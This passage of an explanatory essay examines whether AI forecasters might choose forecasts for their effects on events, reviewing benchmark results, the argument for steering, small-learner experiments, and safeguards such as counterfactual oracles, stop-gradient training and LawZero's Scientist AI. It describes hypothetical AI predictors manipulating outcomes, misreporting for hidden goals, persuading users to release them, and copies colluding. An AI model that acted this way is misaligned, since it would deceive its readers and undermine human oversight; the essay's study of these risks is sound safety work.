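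If the forecast rose sharply, depositors might guess which bank forecasters had in mind, because fewer banks are large enough to matter here. A high forecast could also lead the government to arrange a rescue before any bank closed, and the question would then resolve no. The public would not see a forecast for each bank, though a regulator could still ask a small panel for those forecasts in confidence.

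### An AI-caused disaster

Manifold's guidance gives this as an example of a market that can never resolve:

> Will all humans die by AI?

If the answer were yes, nobody would be left to collect a payout, so traders have no financial reason to buy yes at any price. The question also has no deadline and does not state what precautions it assumes. A forecast that alarmed governments could therefore make itself wrong, and nobody could tell whether it had. A replacement has to ask about a smaller disaster that people would survive to score:

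> **If a US federal law requiring outside safety tests before the release of the most capable AI systems is in force on 30 June 2027**, will an AI system cause a disaster between 1 July 2027 and 30 June 2028?
>
> **If no such law is in force on that date**, will an AI system cause a disaster in the same period?
>
> A disaster is an event that kills at least 100 people or does at least $10 billion of damage, and that would not have happened without actions that an AI system took and no person intended. Deliberate attacks by people using AI do not count. Three experts, whom the site names before forecasting opens, will decide by 31 December 2028, from published evidence, whether a disaster happened. The site annuls the question whose condition is false.

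Metaculus annuls the half of a conditional pair whose condition fails, and it appoints "Resolution Councils" to settle especially important questions. Excluding deliberate attacks from a question removes the most obvious way for someone to cause a disaster to make their forecast correct, and using a site without betting would also weaken the motive.

If the forecasts persuade Congress to pass the law, both can still be accurate, but nobody will be able to score the forecast that assumed no law. AI companies might also read the forecasts and take more care, which would make the disaster less likely whether or not the law passes. The difference between the two forecasts may not show the law's effect, since Congress might pass it only after seeing signs of danger. A forecast about 100 deaths also gives only weak evidence about the risk of human extinction.

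## Whether an AI predictor would choose forecasts for their effects

In 2026, AI systems often supply forecasts, and the best of them now forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, which is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

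Results on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the accuracy of the top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as was the accuracy of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores in the autumn as 68.8 for the best AI, 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to events that all happened would score 68.9, which is a Brier loss of about 0.097.

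The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, also objects that some systems may be repackaging the market prices ForecastBench shows them. Dominus (2026) checked this for 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none clearly beat the price it was given, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. An AI that repeats a market price adds little influence of its own, except by passing the price on to people who would not have looked it up.

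People already trade on such forecasts and take advice from them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports a forecasting company founder's claim that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company charged Alexander $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. In *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports that the investing app Public began in September to let customers' AI agents trade on real-world events or use prediction-market prices to manage their other investments. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents three companies' AI forecasts, with their reasoning, alongside human experts' forecasts.

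### Why one model may matter more than one forecaster

Suppose that if every depositor consulted the same forecaster, each extra percentage point in the forecast would raise the chance of a bank run by half a point. If the effect is proportional to the audience, the response function has a slope of 0.01 for a columnist whom 2% of depositors read. For a model that 40% consult, the slope is 0.2, as in the earlier example f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p.

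Suppose the accurate forecast is 30% in both cases. The columnist's score-maximising forecast is 29.8%, which lowers the expected Brier loss by only 0.000004. The model's score-maximising forecast is 23.3%, which lowers it by 0.0027, more than 600 times as much. The model's audience is only 20 times larger, but the gain from misreporting grows roughly with the square of the audience.

Several AI forecasters may also behave like a single forecaster. According to Alexander, an AI forecaster is usually a frontier model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides its research. Systems built on the same model may share its mistakes. When Alexander asked two companies' systems for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, one gave 7% and the other 8.8%. But a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, so the systems may have agreed simply because that is a sensible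 answer.

A market of many small traders also loses its protection against misreporting if they all follow one model that shifts their forecasts together, because they then have the influence of a single large trader.

### The argument for steering

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is the best-known informal statement of the worry. A company is building a machine that will predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that if everybody uses the machine, its answers will shape events. Several predictions might each come true if the machine made them, and it would somehow have to pick one. The company's head suggests picking at random, and the intern replies that the choice is too important for that.

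The story's problem is the one the newspaper faced when 10%, 60% and 90% were all accurate forecasts of a bank run. The argument for steering goes further, because it predicts which forecast the machine would choose:

1. Developers select the system for accurate forecasts.
2. Its forecasts affect some of the events they describe.
3. The system can represent this effect.
4. It therefore favours forecasts that make events easier to predict.

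*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) treats self-fulfilling prophecies as a risk of using powerful AI models as predictors. Hudson cites it for the most extreme version of the worry, that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz making a similar point about companies and governments, that the only sure way to predict where someone will be tomorrow is to control where they go.

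The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Strictly proper scoring rules reward forecasts that make events more predictable, as the earlier results on scoring showed, but a reward can exist without a system learning to pursue it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates three conditions. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the score, *revealed* if the learner would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does it. For example, a student could raise an exam mark by reading the answers beforehand, but that possibility doesn't affect how the student prepares if the answers are locked away.

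### What training rewards

Developers can train a forecaster on questions that have already resolved. Its forecast for a 2024 election can't change the result, so training gives no extra reward to a forecast that would have changed the result if published before the vote.

The most common training method gives no direct reward for influence even on live questions. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction reduces the loss, and the usual calculation treats the outcome as a fixed number. With the Brier loss, the average push on the forecast is then 2(p − f(p)), which is zero when the forecast is accurate. But the true slope of the expected loss is

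2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

In the example with f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p, the first term is zero at 30% and the second is 0.08, so a slightly lower forecast would have a lower expected loss. Standard training leaves out the second term, so it settles at 30% instead of 23.3%, where the expected loss is lowest.

Reinforcement learning tries out various forecasts and strengthens the ones that score well. Training this way on past questions still can't reward influence, but training on live questions can, because a forecast of 23.3% then scores better on average than one of 30%. A developer could therefore accidentally start rewarding influence just by moving this kind of training from past questions to live ones.

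The difference in reward might be too small to learn from. The two forecasts differ in expected loss by only 0.0027, and the loss on a single question varies far more. A learner would need roughly 50,000 independent questions with each forecast before the difference was twice its standard error. With the stronger influence f(p) = 0.16 + 0.6p, where reporting 0% has an expected loss 0.08 lower than the accurate forecast of 40%, about 90 questions with each would be enough. So the danger from this kind of training comes mostly from questions where forecasts have a lot of influence.

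### What past questions leave open

A system trained only on past questions will still make forecasts that affect events once people use it. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that this training does not determine how the system will then choose its forecasts. It could estimate the probability and report it, or it could report whatever number has the best expected score. Both policies give identical answers on every past question, so no amount of such training can select between them.

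A system that maximises its score and one that reports its estimate of what is likely behave differently when the forecast influences the outcome. Even between two forecasts that would both be accurate, the first system would choose the one with the better expected score, while the second needs some other way to choose.

Rubi and Johannes think training may favour the honest policy because it is simpler. Both policies have to estimate the probability, but the other also has to work out which report would score best, and on past questions this extra work doesn't improve the score. The argument is reasonable, but probably weaker for current systems than for a network that only forecasts. Forecasting companies build on general-purpose models that developers have already trained to carry out tasks, so these models can choose actions by their expected results before anyone asks them for a forecast.

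A related disagreement is about whether a predictor would be *myopic*, meaning that it would choose each forecast only for its score on that question. One reader of the post thought that predictors would obviously be myopic by default. A co-author replied that myopia was more likely than not, but that nothing in the training encouraged it and there was no way to guarantee or test for it. Another reader warned that training on human feedback could make a myopic predictor stop being myopic.

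Myopia would rule out only the broader schemes, because a myopic system can still gain by making the event in its current question more predictable. A system that instead tried to minimise its total error over every question it would ever answer might steer people towards asking easy questions, or none. The claim about dead humans depends on an aim this broad, because a system scored on one forecast about a bank gains nothing from the deaths of people who have no effect on that bank.

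### Influence, and knowing about it

The second step of the argument is clearly true of some questions and false of many others. ForecastBench, for example, draws some of its questions from economic and financial data series, most of which a single forecast will hardly move. The step is more plausible for bank runs and for institutions that act on forecasts under a fixed rule than for elections, where measured effects are small.

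The third step requires more of a system than ordinary forecasting does. To represent its own influence, the system has to answer conditional questions such as "What would happen if I published 60%?" Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there expected the ability to improve gradually, and in November 2026 they thought AI systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters.

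A system would also have to know that somebody will publish its answer and roughly who will read it. It would not need to have seen an example of a forecast affecting its outcome in training, because a capable enough model could work out from general knowledge that a trusted forecast of a bank run might cause one.

### Four routes to steering

Hudson lists four ways steering could arise even if developers never deliberately train a system on the effects of its forecasts. In one, which Rubi and Johannes describe, the system generalises from past questions to a world where its forecasts affect outcomes.

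Another is search, where a system considers many possible forecasts and chooses the one with the best expected score, either because someone designed it to or because it learned to. Current forecasting systems search a lot, but apparently in a different way. The Forecasting Research Institute says Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, looks up recent information, combines several models' forecasts and uses another model to produce the final number. Nothing in this description involves comparing the effects of publishing different numbers, though the models could still do so in their own reasoning.

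Selection among finished systems could also produce steering. Suppose a company runs two equally skilful versions on live questions, and one gives more extreme forecasts when depositors follow its forecasts. If those forecasts are self-fulfilling, that version may score better, and the company will then keep it. This can happen even if nobody at the company has thought about influence and neither version represents it. Competition between companies can have the same effect, because customers and investors will prefer the system with the best record.

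Hudson's remaining route is training without gradients. An evolutionary method, for example, makes random changes to a population of systems and copies the ones that score best. If the systems are scored on live events, every effect of their forecasts counts towards whether they are copied.

Of these routes, search requires something close to the third step, a model of each forecast's effects. Selection and evolution don't require such a model, but they need enough live questions for the difference to be distinguishable from luck. The figures of 50,000 and 90 questions apply to them too.

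### Experiments with small learners

Krueger and colleagues showed that selection can make a learner steer outcomes even if it would otherwise ignore its influence on them. In their simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes exactly zero on the next turn, and so perfectly predictable. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current turn and reduces it by 1 on the next.

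Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies from the best 20% and randomly varies the settings that control learning. Large populations often learned the trick, even though the loss function was the same. They were more likely to learn it when replacements were frequent.

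The predictor in this test consisted of just two adjustable numbers. It had no model of the world and could not represent its own influence, so the third step of the argument is not always necessary.

In a second test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Defecting gained half a point immediately but lost a full point in the next round. The agent's training objective counted only the current round's points, so it should always have defected. With population-based training, agents often cooperated instead.

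Some agents that used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, also cooperated, without any selection between copies. In three of five runs, they cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time, probably because an agent mostly repeats its last move. When it cooperates, it has usually cooperated the round before and is collecting the benefit, so cooperating looks better than it is. A forecaster could in principle learn from the same kind of coincidence. If its alarming forecasts tend to come several in a row, and each one makes the next event more predictable, alarming forecasts will seem to earn better scores.

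Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles its users will click. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less. The system became accurate faster with population-based training than with ordinary training, and its users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Some change happened under either method because the researchers had built it into the simulation. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy was above 60%, and caused less below that. If the same holds for real forecasters, more accurate ones are more likely to steer the outcomes they predict.

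It is unclear how far these results apply to companies that sell forecasts. A company that compares a few versions every few months selects much more weakly than an algorithm that replaces a fifth of a large population at short intervals, and Krueger and colleagues found less steering with smaller populations and longer intervals. But the companies' systems are far more capable than a model with two adjustable numbers.

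Hudson's small networks learned to push a simulated decision-maker towards predictable actions, which is further evidence that steering can arise when training takes a forecast's effects into account. Neither set of experiments involved a language model forecasting real events. ForecastBench and the Metaculus comparison do involve such models, but they measure only accuracy, which steering would improve. Together, the experiments and comparisons show that steering is possible and that some AI systems forecast well enough for it to matter, but they don't show whether any of those systems steers.

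### Accident, predictability and other goals

Three different things could lie behind a forecast that changes an event, and they call for different amounts of concern.

The influence may be accidental, as when a system honestly reports one of several forecasts about a bank run, each of which would prove accurate if published. Rubi and Johannes suggest that such forecasts will usually look acceptable to their readers, because people tend to change their plans when they learn that those plans will turn out badly. They note an exception for cases where each person does best by joining in, such as selling shares before an expected fall. A bank run is another such case.

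A system may instead have learned to favour predictable outcomes, as in the argument for steering. Such a system would have no preference about whether the bank fails. It would understate a low chance of failure and overstate a high one.

A system may also use its forecasts to pursue a goal unrelated to accuracy. For example, it might understate the chance that a law will pass because it acquired a preference against the law elsewhere in training. Testing the system on past questions would not reveal this, because misreporting an event that is already over would make the forecast less accurate without changing the event. An AI agent that trades for profit has a more ordinary goal of this type. Its developers reward it for making money, so it has the same reasons as a human trader to move a price or change the event it depends on.

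Researchers could tell these cases apart by the direction of a system's errors. Suppose they simulate two questions with the response functions f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p and f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p, and the system knows how people will respond.

| What drives the forecast | Forecast when 30% is accurate | Forecast when 70% is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting | 30% | 70% |
| Best expected Brier score | 23.3% | 76.7% |
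| Making the event more likely | Above 30% | Above 70% |
| Making the event less likely | Below 30% | Below 70% |

A single question would not be enough, because a system could forecast 23.3% on the first question either to get a better score or to prevent the event.

Ordinary overconfidence would also produce the pattern in the second row. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. To distinguish overconfidence from steering, the researchers would need a second set of questions with the same true probabilities, where the system knows that nobody will see its forecast until the event is over. Overconfidence should appear in both sets, but steering only in the first.

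Strategy games may offer a more realistic setting. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the game *Civilization*, to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again. They could measure the response function directly by showing the players a different forecast each time. They could then ask an AI system to forecast the same game, tell it that the players will see its forecast, and check whether it gives the accurate number or the one that would score best.

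## Ways to get AI forecasts that do not steer the outcome

A newspaper that prints an AI system's forecasts of bank runs can try to remove the reward for steering without knowing whether the system would steer. To compare the proposals, suppose depositors respond to printed forecasts according to the bank-run function, so 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Suppose also the chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints nothing. A system that optimized only its Brier score on printed forecasts would report 100%, which would raise the chance of a run to about 95%.

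### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, an AI predictor scored only when nobody reads its answer. In the newspaper's version, a computer draws a random number each morning. In 99% of cases, it ends the system's task with a score of zero, and the newspaper then prints the forecast. In the other 1%, it hides the forecast from everyone, waits to see whether the bank has a run, and scores the forecast automatically.

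If the system reports p, its expected Brier loss is

0.01 × [(p − 0.2)² + 0.16].

The chance of a run on a hidden occasion is 20% whatever the system reports, so the second term is fixed and the best report is 20%. Armstrong and O'Rourke had a more dramatic danger in mind, an AI that writes an answer persuading its users to release it from its restrictions. Under their design, such an answer would not improve the AI's score, because the AI is scored only on answers that nobody reads.

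When the newspaper prints 20%, the actual chance falls to about 16%, so the forecast is slightly wrong for its readers. The error can be much larger. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict 6 for a company that would have made 6, and publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8. Only a published prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

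Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone reading it knows it was not hidden. This is a good objection for depositors, who want to know how safe their money is now, but a weaker one for officials deciding whether to act. In the outbreak example, where officials act only on a forecast above 50%, the oracle would report 100%, the officials would act, and there would be no outbreak. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want this kind of self-defeating prediction.

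The design also helps with scoring a default that never happens. Because the computer chooses the hidden occasions at random, they are a fair sample of what happens without a warning. The drawback is that the officials get no warning on those occasions, and the outbreaks happen.

Several other things can go wrong:

- **Silence may have its own effect.** If depositors are used to seeing a forecast every morning, a blank space could alarm them. The oracle would then predict what happens after a blank space, which is different from what would happen if the newspaper had never printed forecasts.
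- **Scored cases are rare.** A daily forecast with a 1% chance of hiding gives fewer than four scored cases a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the model that the system uses for planning, so the newspaper can print every forecast. But nobody then observes the unread world, and the answer is only as good as the system's model of it.
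- **Lying becomes cheap for a system with another goal.** Suppose the system prefers, for some unrelated reason, that the bank fail. Reporting 90% instead of 20% adds 0.49 to its loss on a hidden occasion, but only 0.0049 on average. Multiplying the hidden scores by 100 would restore the penalty, at the cost of making the scores much noisier.

The most important objection in 2026 is that people may still read other predictors' forecasts when one is hidden. Suppose a rival website publishes forecasts from its own counterfactual oracle, and depositors respond to the website whenever the newspaper's forecast is missing. The chance of a run is then f(b), where b is the website's forecast, so the newspaper's best report is f(b). Likewise, the website's best report is f(a), where a is the newspaper's forecast. Both are right if they both report 90%, but also if they both report 10% or both report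 60%, so there are again several accurate forecasts, which hiding was meant to prevent. Neither oracle gains by changing its own forecast, so their influence on depositors is accidental, but a run is just as likely as if it were deliberate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer to a question and then asking a second oracle. A newspaper can follow that advice with its own systems by hiding all their answers at the same time, but it cannot make competing companies and prediction markets hide theirs.

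### Allowing only a few answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits the system to a short list of answers that people have judged safe. A system limited to "yes" or "no", for example, cannot write a persuasive message. People always read the answer, and the system earns a reward if the answer turns out to be right.

However, even a one-word forecast can start a bank run. Suppose a system is asked whether a run will happen, and depositors treat "yes" as a forecast of 100% and "no" as a forecast of 0%. "Yes" then proves correct 94.6% of the time and "no" 91.9% of the time. A system rewarded for being right would therefore say yes, even though the right answer would have been no if it had stayed silent.

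Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that this design works worst on questions where an answer can make an unlikely event likely. They recommend it for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the system answers. That excludes most of the reflexive questions for which a newspaper would need protection.

The design does address a different danger, which is that AI forecasters can persuade readers through the written explanations they usually add. An explanation gives them much more room to persuade than the forecast itself, which has only 101 possible values when given in whole percentages. A cautious newspaper could print the number alone, though readers would then have less basis for judging it.

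Splitting a question between several systems can defeat the limit on message length. Suppose people consider any 5-bit message safe, which allows 32 answers, but want to choose among 1,024, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two systems for 5 bits each. But if nobody can check the first half of the answer before asking for the second, the two systems could each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend scoring and shutting down the first system before starting the next.

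### Training that treats the outcome as given

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analyse where training leads when it takes each outcome as given and ignores the forecast's influence on it, as ordinary gradient descent does. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient* because the software uses the outcome in the calculation but blocks the learning signal from passing back through it. Suppose the newspaper prints a forecast for each of many similar banks and adjusts the system after every outcome.

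With the Brier score, the average adjustment is

new p = p + 2η(f(p) − p),

where η sets the size of each step. With η = 0.05, the forecast moves a tenth of the way towards the actual chance each time. The average adjustment is zero only when f(p) = p, so the system can settle only at an accurate forecast. Reporting 100%, the forecast with the best expected score, is not a resting point, because only 94.6% of the banks would fail and training would pull the forecast down.

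Treutlein and Hudson prove that forecasts that start close to a fixed point converge to it if the slope of f there is below 1 and the steps are small enough. In the bank-run example, the slope is below 1 at 10% and 90% but not at 60%. A system whose first forecast is 55% therefore tends to end up at 10%, and one that starts at 65% tends to end up at 90%. Whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail then depends on the random numbers a programmer used to initialise the network, rather than on anyone's decision.

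Luck in the early results can matter too. Treutlein and Hudson also analyse a "backwards-facing" oracle, which learns to minimise its average loss over all past outcomes. Under the Brier score, this forecast is the share of past banks that failed. If two of the first three banks happen to fail, the forecast becomes 67%, above the dividing line at 60%, and later forecasts will tend to drift towards 90%.

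Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this kind of training to rewarding the expected score, because the system reports what it believes and does not search for the outcome that suits it best. They think the safest option is to ask only about things forecasts cannot influence. Where that isn't possible, people could try to ensure that only one accurate forecast exists and that it is safe. For the bank, a government guarantee that made depositors less sensitive to forecasts might be enough.

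Developers can easily bypass the block by accident. Reinforcement learning on live questions bypasses it, and so does selection between copies of a system, which often led Krueger and colleagues' simple predictor to steer. A search over training methods that keeps whichever produces the best total score would also bypass it. Even if the block holds, a more capable system might acquire an aim in training that leads it to behave differently on new questions.

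### Competition between copies of one model

Under Hudson's zero-sum scoring, which rewards each predictor for being more accurate than its rival, the newspaper would print the chance of a run both with and without a government guarantee. Two copies of one model are more likely to know the same things, as Hudson's theorem requires, but they also share the same mistakes. If both wrongly believe that a guarantee would be useless, neither is penalized for saying so.

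Copies may also expect each other to act alike. Suppose the chance of a run is 40% without a guarantee, and both copies report 5%, so the government does nothing. One copy could gain 0.35², or about 0.12, by reporting 40% instead. But if each copy assumes the other will report the same number, it expects a score of zero for any forecast, so the score gives it no reason to be honest.

Competition removes one motive for collusion, because two zero-sum predictors cannot both earn a positive score, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's two systems could both gain from a joint message. Zero-sum predictors could still cooperate if they shared a goal that outweighed the score. Hudson's small networks became less manipulative even when trained against exact copies, but they were far too simple to reason about what a copy would do.

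### The Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and give probabilities without having goals of its own. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is now building it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a non-technical account of the design, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal case for its safety.

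The Scientist AI's training data would record who said what. A columnist's sentence "The bank is insolvent" would become "The columnist wrote on 3 March that the bank is insolvent", which is true even if the bank is sound. Whether the bank is insolvent would be treated as a hidden fact, and the system would have to estimate its probability from all the evidence. Ordinary language models, by contrast, learn to continue text, much of it written by people trying to persuade or reassure someone. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training on attributed statements in this way keeps the system from imitating the goals and deception in human writing.

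Bengio and colleagues also forbid any training signal that depends on what the system's published forecasts cause. The system learns from a fixed data set, and developers may not choose between versions by how well they forecast after release. Later outcomes can be included as ordinary records in a new data set for a future system. These rules would stop developers from accidentally selecting systems that steer outcomes, though customers could still do so by choosing the systems with the best track records.

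The system answers questions such as "What would be the chance of a run if the newspaper printed 30%?", for which the right answer is just under 25%. It does not have to find a forecast that remains accurate after publication. Asking this question for every possible forecast reveals the whole response function. Separate software then selects what to print, using criteria that people have written down and can audit.

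Bengio and colleagues let these criteria favour the accurate forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm. The newspaper would then print 10%. The software can also withhold a forecast that would raise the odds of harm too far above the odds with no forecast. Printing 90% would change the odds of a run from 4 to 1 against to 9 to 1 in favour, so a sensible limit would rule it out.

This still steers the outcome, but openly, and people rather than the predictor choose the direction. Everything then depends on the criteria:

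- Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future", so that the choice ignores consequences. If that means the one closest to 50%, the newspaper would print 60%, and the bank would probably fail.
- When no forecast is accurate, Bengio and colleagues allow the software to print one that comes close. In the outbreak example, the smallest error comes from printing exactly 50%, which guarantees an outbreak. Printing 51% would prevent it, and the error would be only one point larger.

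**Reporting a range.** Heitzig thinks any choice between accurate forecasts could let a system pursue hidden goals, and proposes a fixed rule that reports a set of probabilities. The system reports the smallest set that contains exactly the chances that could result if readers acted on the set or any part of it. If a higher forecast never lowers the chance, and readers never react more extremely to a range than to the numbers inside it, the smallest interval runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated revision would reach from there. For the bank, that is 10% to 20%.

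The predictor has nothing left to choose, but a small change in the chance with no forecast can change the range a lot. If that chance were 59%, the range would be 10% to 59%, and if it were 61%, the range would be 61% to 90%. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every accurate forecast, but here that range would be 10% to 90%, which would give depositors very little information. Readers may also find any range unsettling. Heitzig's worked example is about a founder who is discouraged by ambiguity. In it, the basic rule without the restriction to intervals produced a continuous range from 10% to about 26% and scattered points above it.

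In their safety theorem, Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof assumes that C has a limit. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that both numbers should be small, but acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

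They expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and serious harm to 100 users would require the predictor to miss the danger 100 times per user, or 10,000 times in all. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They say the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The errors might not be independent, since one systematic mistake about what counts as a dangerous message could produce all 10,000.

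The argument applies poorly to a bank run. If the predictor wrongly estimated that printing 90% would leave the bank safe, that one error could be enough to start a run. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a long campaign to escape human control than to the newspaper's problem.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design would fail in the same ways as AI systems with goals, and doubts that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. That doubt applied to the 2025 proposal, which said the system would have no awareness of its own situation. The 2026 version largely drops this claim, since the predictor has to forecast the effects of its own published answers. This makes the forecasts more useful, but it also gives the system the knowledge it would need to steer the outcome, so the safety case depends on training never giving it a reason to do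 so.

In practice, nobody can check the predictor's answers about forecasts that the newspaper does not print. Fornasiere and colleagues call the accuracy of such answers an open problem, and Heitzig raises the same difficulty about the set-valued version. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the training data small artificial cases in which forecasts influence outcomes, but a system trained on these cases might still misjudge a panic among real depositors.

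Another objection is that companies want AI agents that act, and a system that only predicts does not replace them. Bengio replied in an interview with Wiblin that such a predictor could soon improve the checks on existing agents by estimating the harm a proposed action would do. For example, it could block an AI trader's plan to start a run on a bank that the trader had bet would fail.

### Comparing the methods

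| Method | What the newspaper prints | What it assumes | Useful information lost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden scoring | 20% | No other influential forecast is public when this one is hidden | The chance after publication | Small network, 26 imaginary companies |
| Limited answers | "Yes" | Every allowed answer is safe | Exact probabilities and reasons | Theoretical argument |
| Outcome treated as given | 10% or 90% | No other part of training rewards influence | Little | Proofs and very small learners |
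| Competing copies | One chance for each government action | The copies do not coordinate | The overall chance | Small networks |
| Scientist AI | 10%, if the criteria favour safety | Accurate answers about forecasts that nobody prints | Little, unless the software withholds the forecast | Proofs; LawZero is testing components |
| Heitzig's range | 10% to 20% | A good estimate of the chance with no forecast | A single number | Proofs and a worked example |

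None of this evidence comes from a capable language model forecasting events that people who read its forecasts could change. LawZero describes its 2026 paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

Hidden scoring is probably the least practical of these methods for a public newspaper, because many other forecasts would still be visible. It suits a regulator better, since regulators can keep all their forecasts confidential and often want to know what will happen if they do nothing. Treating the outcome as given takes almost no extra effort and is already how most networks learn from labelled examples, so a developer would need a good reason to train a forecaster on live scores instead.

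The newspaper could also use one part of the Scientist AI without waiting for the rest. It could ask an existing AI system what would happen after each of several possible forecasts, and let an editor choose among the accurate ones and publish the reasons for the choice. A system that steers toward a particular outcome could still misstate the effects of each forecast. But the editor would at least know there was a choice, which would not be clear from a single number produced by the same system.
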